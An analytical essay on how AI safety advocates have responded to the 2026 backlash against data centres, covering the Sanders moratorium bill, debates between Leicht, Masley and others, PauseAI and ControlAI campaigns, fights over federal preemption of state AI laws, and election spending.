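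Leicht expects opponents to blame all safety organisations for the worst behaviour of a popular movement. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer reports that the suspect had posted messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and that PauseAI condemned the attack. Unlike Leicht, the article argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. It notes that decades of climate campaigning about the fate of the planet haven't led to the violence one might expect. One attack can't show which view is right, but an alliance with a much larger movement would certainly give safety groups more people to answer for.

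Discussing the Sanders bill in *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht says he thinks a pause could reduce catastrophic risk only with an enforceable international treaty, because otherwise compute, money and researchers would move to another country. The coalition behind a pause includes people worried about jobs, inequality and the environment, who have more votes than safety advocates and care less about treaties. When politicians need a win before an election, he expects them to pass the domestic halt and put off the treaty, which he thinks would be worse for safety than no pause.

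He argues, in part, that AI development has so far gone better than it might have. Frontier models need huge sites that governments can find, several private companies compete to build them, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If the industry collapsed and started again elsewhere, those advantages might not return.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the idea that a pause means starting again and argues that a pause is meant to gain time to make AI safer. It also says that who leads the race matters little if the race ends in extinction. It finds Leicht's political forecast oddly precise, because safety advocates would have to be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. It argues that safety advocates should try to steer the anti-AI movement, since that movement is already under way.

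Leicht responded beneath the reply that he mainly fears for the reputation of safety advocates, not for the movement. That makes his forecast more plausible than the reply suggests, because one bad alliance can damage a small group's reputation even if the group can't muster the many votes needed to keep an export ban in a bill.

Leicht's own alternative is to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then add independent audits of AI companies, and finally pass targeted laws to fix any problems the audits find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what happens if an audit finds that a model is too dangerous to build. Leicht describes the last step too vaguely to answer that, and a government that had spent years treating a pause as unthinkable might not be able to impose one in time.

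### Has the cause become partisan?

Many critics of the Sanders bill expected it to turn AI safety into a left-wing issue. Purser thought it might, but she also wrote in Asterisk that it could push Republicans to think harder about governing AI, instead of going along with President Trump's wish to build faster.

Opposition to data centres among voters is still bipartisan, though perhaps less evenly so than in the spring. Most Republicans opposed a local data centre in each of the four local polls compared earlier.

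Republican officials have also supported limits. *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reports that in June Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a firm supporter of Trump, urged state legislators to regulate data centre development aggressively. He paused grid approvals two months later. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, complained that data centres were pushing up electricity costs so that a chatbot could "corrupt some 13 year old kid", according to Energy Central's *New York lawmakers propose a 3-year pause on new data centers*. Senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium in November.

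In Congress, support for a national halt looks partisan. All 20 House co-sponsors of the moratorium bill in November were Democrats, and many Democratic candidates had just campaigned against data centres. By contrast, the new federal rules that make data centres pay for their own grid connections passed with votes from both parties. Republicans have been much more willing to limit what data centres cost their neighbours than to stop construction nationwide.

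It is harder to tell whether any of this has hurt AI safety. Abbott's and DeSantis's complaints are about electricity, growth and children, so they don't show that Republicans have accepted the case about catastrophic risk. There is also little sign that the bill has driven Republicans away from regulating AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties were warning in July about how much capital, information and political power a handful of AI companies held. The prediction would look right if Republicans who had supported rules for frontier models began to reject those rules because they saw them as part of the campaign against data centres.

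### Have data centre limits crowded out laws on AI models?

New York is the best available test of Masley's fear about public credit because it has both kinds of rule. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which covers the largest AI developers, and later ordered the state's pause on permits for big data centres. The RAISE Act didn't prevent the pause, but because it came first, New York can't show whether a government that has already restricted data centres would still be willing to regulate models. The governor's office tied the pause to "consistent standards" for responsible data centre development, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). The state can meet that goal without regulating AI models.

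Illinois also has a law on AI developers, and seven of November's local ballot measures on data centres were held there. A town's vote on a construction site needn't take time away from the state legislature. Data centre restrictions are more likely to crowd out laws on AI developers when both proposals compete for the same legislators' time, as they could in several states in 2027.

Sanders, the federal politician most closely identified with the moratorium, didn't treat it as enough. Six months after introducing it, he proposed a bill to halt the training of large models and ban superintelligence. By early November, that bill had fewer House co-sponsors than the moratorium. The difference fits Masley's theory that restricting data centres is the easier way to look tough, but the moratorium had also been open to co-sponsors for longer, and the second bill includes prison sentences.

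The November elections give Masley's theory some support. Three winning candidates for governor had called for pauses on data centres, and Sherrod Brown had attacked his opponent over them in Ohio's Senate race. These promises and attacks about construction show that data centres were useful in a campaign, but not that the candidates thought a moratorium was a sufficient response to AI. Gina Hinojosa in Texas, for example, wanted her pause to last only until the legislature could pass restrictions. A pollster could test the theory more directly by describing Masley's two candidates to voters and asking which is tougher on AI.

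An extreme demand can make a milder one look reasonable, which social scientists call the "radical flank effect". Leicht doubted that the Sanders bill would do this, because moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours and offered no milder version. He was partly wrong, since Representative Frank Pallone later held the moratorium in reserve as a threat while he pursued milder federal rules. The spread of local bans may also have helped Congress pass its law on grid costs.

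But Leicht had also predicted that if moderates borrowed from the movement, they would take its more popular concerns and leave out catastrophic risk. Pallone's proposed rules are about pollution, siting and electricity costs, and the law that Congress passed has no safety requirements for AI models. So far, the radical demand has helped people worried about their bills much more than people worried about losing control of AI.

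That could change if AI itself became a bigger political issue. Andy Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, expects a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, Axios reports. People angry about job losses would care more about what AI models can do than people angry about noise from cooling fans, though they might prefer a tax or a ban on layoffs to safety tests.

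### What the two sides disagree about

Several of the disputes are about facts that evidence could settle. One is how much construction moves elsewhere when a town or a country refuses it. Another is whether safety advocates can influence a coalition in which they are a small minority, and the laws passed so far support Leicht's position on this. The most important is how likely a catastrophe is if development continues as it is. People who expect extinction by default will accept a clumsy pause that might help, while those who think governments are gradually learning to manage the risk have more to lose if a pause backfires. Much of the disagreement between Leicht and his critics comes from their different estimates of this risk, and arguments about coalitions won't resolve it.

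Other disputes are about values. Masley thinks people should be honest about simple facts, however important their cause. Few of his opponents defend lying, but some would leave a wrong claim about water uncorrected if correcting it would lose an ally. The two sides also disagree about who should decide. Masley finds the politics of the backlash disturbingly illiberal, and believes most communities would accept data centres if they understood the full costs and benefits. People who want a broad movement often see public control of AI as a goal in itself. To them, a town that refuses a data centre has exercised a right that AI companies rarely give anyone, even if the refusal doesn't slow AI at all.

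Both sides have conceded more than their headlines suggest.

| Source | Position | Concession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masley | The backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety | A national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy |
| Leicht | Safety advocates should oppose a pause | A government could enact one, and the anti-AI movement will happen anyway |
| Purser, in Asterisk | Congress should regulate AI directly | The bill might prompt better proposals from both parties |
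| Transformer | Safety advocates need a mass movement | It is reasonable to feel uneasy about taking up every complaint at once |
| *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* | Safety advocates should join the movement and steer it | Leicht's arguments make sense given his other beliefs |

Some safety advocates who oppose the Sanders bill would most like it to make a pause respectable in Washington and then fail, leaving room for a treaty on superintelligence that governments could verify by monitoring data centres. They also accept that a 6 to 12 month halt might do some good if it delayed the most important decisions until after the 2028 presidential election.

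Masley's concession means that he and the bill's supporters disagree less than their tone implies. He could accept the outcome that many of them want, but mainly doubts that local campaigns will lead to it. Towns and governors can't control chip exports, so local victories would have to lead members of Congress to adopt measures that none of the local rules contain.

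## What have safety advocates done about the movement, and with what results?

Safety advocates have taken different approaches to the movement. ControlAI, a campaign group, refuses to support data centre moratoriums, while several well-known researchers helped Bernie Sanders make the case for one. Other groups joined unions and populists to defend state AI laws, or spent millions of dollars on a congressional primary. So far these efforts have changed what some politicians say about AI much more than what AI companies are allowed to do.

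### Asking for limits on AI itself

ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. On its page about its American work, it says it doesn't support data centre moratoriums because they don't deal with the risk of extinction, and it rejects AI deregulation for the same reason. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* adds that the companies' real goal is superintelligence rather than new data centres. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have said they are building it, and a ban on construction in one country doesn't forbid that. ControlAI would rather have countries make their bans conditional on each other, so that none stops alone.

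This is a good argument against treating a moratorium as enough. It is a weaker reason not to support a national one, because companies short of computing capacity would probably progress more slowly even if their goal stayed the same.

ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and over 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials. Those figures measure effort, whereas success would be a law or treaty against superintelligence. The closest to that is Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't passed. ControlAI's briefings may have won over some of the bill's co-sponsors, but Sanders had heard the same case from several other people, and the number of messages doesn't show whether any of them changed a member's mind.

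PauseAI, an international network of volunteers, wants a binding treaty to pause the most advanced general-purpose AI and doesn't want any country to pause alone, as da Rui and Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A national data centre moratorium wouldn't meet that demand. Da Rui and Fournes, who runs PauseAI, want to keep the group separate from general anti-AI feeling, partly because they find some of it inflammatory and occasionally violent. They also say parts of the industry are trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they don't want the public to see PauseAI that way.

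In practice, PauseAI works with people who have other complaints about AI. It organised its February 2026 London march with groups concerned about AI's present-day harms. About 300 people took part, which da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest up to then. They say that marchers who had come because of current harms came to support a pause of their own accord, though this is the organisers' account of their own event. PauseAI has since run a campaign about jobs to interest people in the larger danger.

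PauseAI's clearest political result came from a conference that same month at the European Parliament, attended by eight of its members. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but said she needed more public support. Another, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The extended code could restrict development on certain conditions once models passed a set level of capability. PauseAI can fairly claim some credit for this suggestion, which isn't yet a rule.

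The group had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and in June it expected to run out of money in October. Its small results are therefore weak evidence against its strategy. But they show that it was far from having the voters Bricmont asked for, while opponents of data centres were already filling council chambers.

PauseAI US, a separate organisation, takes a looser approach. Felix de Simone, its organising director, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with any concern about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. He wants to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, doubts that a broad alliance can work. He expects people with a poor understanding of the problem to outnumber safety advocates, and says the two groups already disagree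 about issues such as data centre water use.

Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, thinks climate campaigners work together despite many disputes because they share one goal, slowing and reversing warming. Screenwriters on strike, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence have no such shared goal, and Rogers suggests they meet regularly to look for one. A moratorium could be that goal only for those who think it would help with their own problem, and ControlAI doesn't think it would.

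The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superintelligence for longer than any of these groups and wants an international agreement to stop its development. Da Rui and Fournes place MIRI alongside ControlAI as an organisation that writes policy and needs others to create demand for it. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training, and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In both cases, the institute asked for limits on AI development rather than data centre construction.

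Private lobbying has so far produced more rules than either protests or mass emails. Transformer credits it with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was planning to weaken and delay its Act. These setbacks are the best evidence for da Rui and Fournes's view that officials who agree with safety advocates also need voters who will hold them to that position.

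### Giving Sanders the argument

Environmental groups, not safety groups, first proposed a national moratorium. Food & Water Watch called for one in October 2025, and in December more than 200 organisations wrote to congressional leaders in support. The letter's concerns were electricity bills and the climate. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first member of Congress to back the groups, according to his office's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

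The bill that Sanders introduced three months later opens with very different concerns. He had warned in 2025 that people might lose control of AI, and he discussed the danger with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, appeared with him in a video that spread widely online. When Sanders announced the bill in another video, he quoted Hinton, the 2023 letter and several technology executives. He mentioned electricity only once, to describe the size of a data centre in Louisiana, and didn't mention water.

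The U.S. Senate version of the bill also cites the later statement on superintelligence. Safety advocates therefore deserve considerable credit for the bill's stated reasons, but almost none for the idea of halting construction. Sanders might also have reached similar conclusions from the executives' predictions, which he quoted at greater length than any safety researcher's.

Safety advocates got a politician whom millions of people already follow to discuss extinction risk, but their effort has not produced a law so far. Someone who thinks the moratorium was a mistake could still consider the conversations worthwhile if they led to the politician's superintelligence bill.

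Environmental campaigners have since adopted part of the safety argument. In June 2026, more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of hyperscale data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In October, campaigners from a partner organisation of Food & Water Watch called on Democrats, in an article for Common Dreams, to make both a moratorium and a ban on superintelligence a top priority in the new year.

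Supporters of an alliance hoped for a joint demand like this one, but the article makes a weaker case on safety than on local harms. It describes rising electricity prices, shrinking water supplies and polluted air. For safety it relies mainly on a poll in which 79% of voters considered safety more important than innovation in AI, and it doesn't explain what superintelligence is or how a government would ban it. The article also appeared the month after Sanders introduced his superintelligence bill, so the campaigners may have followed him rather than any safety group. A better sign of success would be environmental groups continuing to ask for the ban after winning limits on data centres.

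Sanders's interest in extinction risk has also annoyed some people on his own side. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are long-standing critics of the AI industry who regard talk of superintelligence as hype. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) mock a panel Sanders hosted on the existential threat of AI, which their podcast describes as part of his "descent into doomerism". The speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, though his appearance doesn't commit the institute to the moratorium. People who oppose AI companies because they think the technology is oversold won't easily campaign beside people who think it could soon overpower humanity.

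Sanders is one target of a larger effort to persuade the public. Safety advocates have sponsored social media posts, worked with the YouTube presenter Hank Green and run an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced online creators. By April 2026, the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Ladish appears, had 5.8 million views on YouTube. That is a far bigger audience than any safety protest has had, although watching a trailer takes much less commitment than attending a council meeting.

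### Trading support for a clause

Shortly before New York's congressional primary in June 2026, one safety advocate proposed a bargain with the data centre movement. Safety advocates would tolerate parts of a moratorium they didn't consider good policy in exchange for some influence over the text. In the advocate's example, a county commissioner is drafting a data centre ban, and a relative who worries about AI asks her to add a clause that forbids companies to release untested models in the county. She objects that this is a matter for the state, but the relative wants the clause anyway because a legal fight over it would make people think about what an untested model is.

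The same advocate suggested adding a clause on frontier models to a statewide ballot measure. Most voters might never notice the clause, but even a failed measure would have put the subject in front of millions of people.

Success would mean an adopted rule that restricts both data centres and AI models. None of the best-documented local rules of 2026 restricts models. The federal moratorium bill covers both, but Sanders was already worried about AI risk, so nobody had to offer him anything in return for his support.

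The plan's obvious weakness is that safety advocates have little to offer in return. Opponents of data centres won nearly all of November's local votes without needing a handful of new allies, and a campaign with a comfortable majority has no reason to accept a clause that its own supporters didn't ask for. Safety advocates might have more to offer where a campaign is short of money or signatures, or where a county needs technical help to define an AI data centre.

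The clause could also weaken the rule it is attached to. A county has authority over land but generally not over software releases, so AI companies would have another reason to sue, and the county would have to pay its lawyers. California limits each ballot initiative to a single subject, and a court would have to decide whether data centres and frontier models count as one. If voters approved a clause they hadn't noticed, their votes would be poor evidence that they wanted it.

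One person who replied to the proposal pointed out that if the developer builds elsewhere, a local ban still helps residents but doesn't help people worried about a global catastrophe. The bargain therefore makes sense only if the clause is worth more to safety advocates than the ban it is attached to.

### Defending state AI laws

Safety groups have formed a firmer alliance with populists against preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. This alliance doesn't require them to take a position on data centres. Along with trade unions, child safety groups and activists from the populist right, they helped to defeat a 2025 proposal in Congress to block state AI laws. With so many groups involved, no single one can claim much of the credit.

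The alliance then faced a harder case in mid-2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the nearly 300-page draft as a trade. The federal government would adopt a version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and make them easier to enforce. It would also strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. In return, the industry would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

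Such a deal could apply duties like those in New York's RAISE Act nationwide. But it might also prevent states from later going further, for instance by requiring companies to get permission before training a model.

Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. According to Leicht, they argued that preemption made it unacceptable and that the draft showed how far the industry had captured Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

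Leicht sees two reasons for the decision. The groups believe they will get better terms if they wait, because states keep passing laws and voters care more about AI each year. They also depend on allies who would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models. A child safety group, for example, gains little from a better-funded laboratory for testing models if it loses the state laws that protect children from chatbots.

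Leicht considers both calculations reasonable but thinks they have serious downsides. He admits that he liked the draft, having argued in 2025 that safety advocates should strike such a deal with the technology investors and officials around President Trump. He worries most about the next politician with an unusual idea. A member of Congress might care about catastrophic risk but disagree with the alliance about copyright, privacy or jobs, and after seeing what happened to Trahan, may decide it is safer to say nothing. He warns that the movement's leaders could come to act like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

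The advertisements are also evidence for his older prediction that a broad coalition would push catastrophic risk into the background. A safety organisation campaigned on its allies' issues even though it had a draft with real safety provisions to campaign on. ARI may have judged that its allies' issues would persuade more voters, but viewers wouldn't have learned from the advertisements that anyone was worried about losing control of AI.

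In December 2026, states could still regulate AI developers, as the alliance wanted, but the alliance had not obtained the better federal law that was supposed to justify waiting. It deserves only modest credit for stopping the draft, because Leicht himself thinks the bill would very likely have failed anyway.

The Democrats' gains in November improved the odds of a federal law, although a bill would still need some Republican support. Waiting is also an odd strategy for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. If they are right, each year without federal rules adds to the risk, and a good law in 2029 could come too late.

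### Spending on elections

The most expensive test of safety advocates' political strength was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for the seat. Leading the Future, the industry fund whose spending in November later achieved little, tried to defeat him. Public First, a network of political funds connected to ARI and unrelated to the polling firm of the same name, supported him. Leicht puts the money behind Bores at $19 million.

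Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won the primary. Bores's supporters had hoped to put someone who understood AI in Congress and to prove that a candidate could survive an attack by the industry, and they achieved neither. Bores might have lost to Lasher even without the industry's spending against him. The fight made Bores better known and drew national attention to the technology companies' election spending.

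In 2025 Leicht doubted that Leading the Future could repeat the success of Fairshake, a fund that had frightened many politicians out of opposing the cryptocurrency industry. Leicht argued that politicians lost nothing by giving way to Fairshake because few voters care about cryptocurrency, whereas many care about AI, and a candidate can gain support by complaining of attacks by big technology companies. The November results fit this argument better than the primary result does.

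In *The Flood*, Leicht applies similar reasoning to safety advocates' money. If one fund supports a candidate, its rival has a reason to oppose that candidate and can often cancel out the spending with a fraction of the money. He says party leaders are advising members to avoid taking a stand on AI, and that some candidates refuse to discuss it at all. Employees of AI companies may soon have far more to give, because several of the companies are preparing to go public. Leicht wants these employees to fund many separate organisations that can speak to different kinds of politician, including politicians who dislike the existing safety groups.

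People who prefer a single strong fund reply that Democrats will write most technology laws and no Democrat can win against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks extra money achieves little once a race is expensive. The primary supports his view, though one race with a strong favourite is weak evidence.

His claim that spending scares candidates away from AI needs qualifying, because many candidates campaigned loudly against data centres in the autumn despite the industry's money. Politicians may have found data centres a safer subject than AI models, since most voters in both parties already opposed having a data centre nearby. That would help explain why so much of the election's argument about AI was about data centres.

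After the elections, another fund, the Guardrails Alliance, tried to turn that anger into a broader programme. The fund, which supports Democrats and describes itself as "not anti-technology", sent every Democratic office in the House and Senate a memo that it called a playbook for channelling voters' anxieties about AI and data centres. Shaunna Thomas of the alliance told Holzman, in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, that the advice came from polling and from focus groups held in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September.

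Thomas says that people in the focus groups were open to using AI themselves but thought companies were developing it too fast. They had little confidence in federal regulators or the companies, and they strongly opposed preemption. They objected most to data centres built specifically for AI. This finding supports the view that the backlash is partly about AI itself, although focus groups are small and a fund with a political aim ran these.

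The memorandum recommends attacking "AI oligarchs" and their political allies as out of step with the public. Thomas wants safety rules for AI and limits on the companies' power before any discussion of how to share the wealth AI creates. Focus group participants had heard about President Trump's proposal for cash payments to communities that accept data centres, and some saw the money as a bribe. A safety advocate could support much of this, but safety is only one part of a programme that is mainly about who holds power over AI.

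Thomas also says that the public regards slowing data centres as a way to slow AI, and that how to do so "remains an open question". The memorandum went out too late in 2026 to have changed any law by December. Its first test comes in January 2027, when the new Congress meets and Democrats decide whether to propose duties for AI developers as well as limits on their data centres. Even then it will be hard to tell how much the memorandum influenced them, because most recipients had just seen the data centre issue help their party win.
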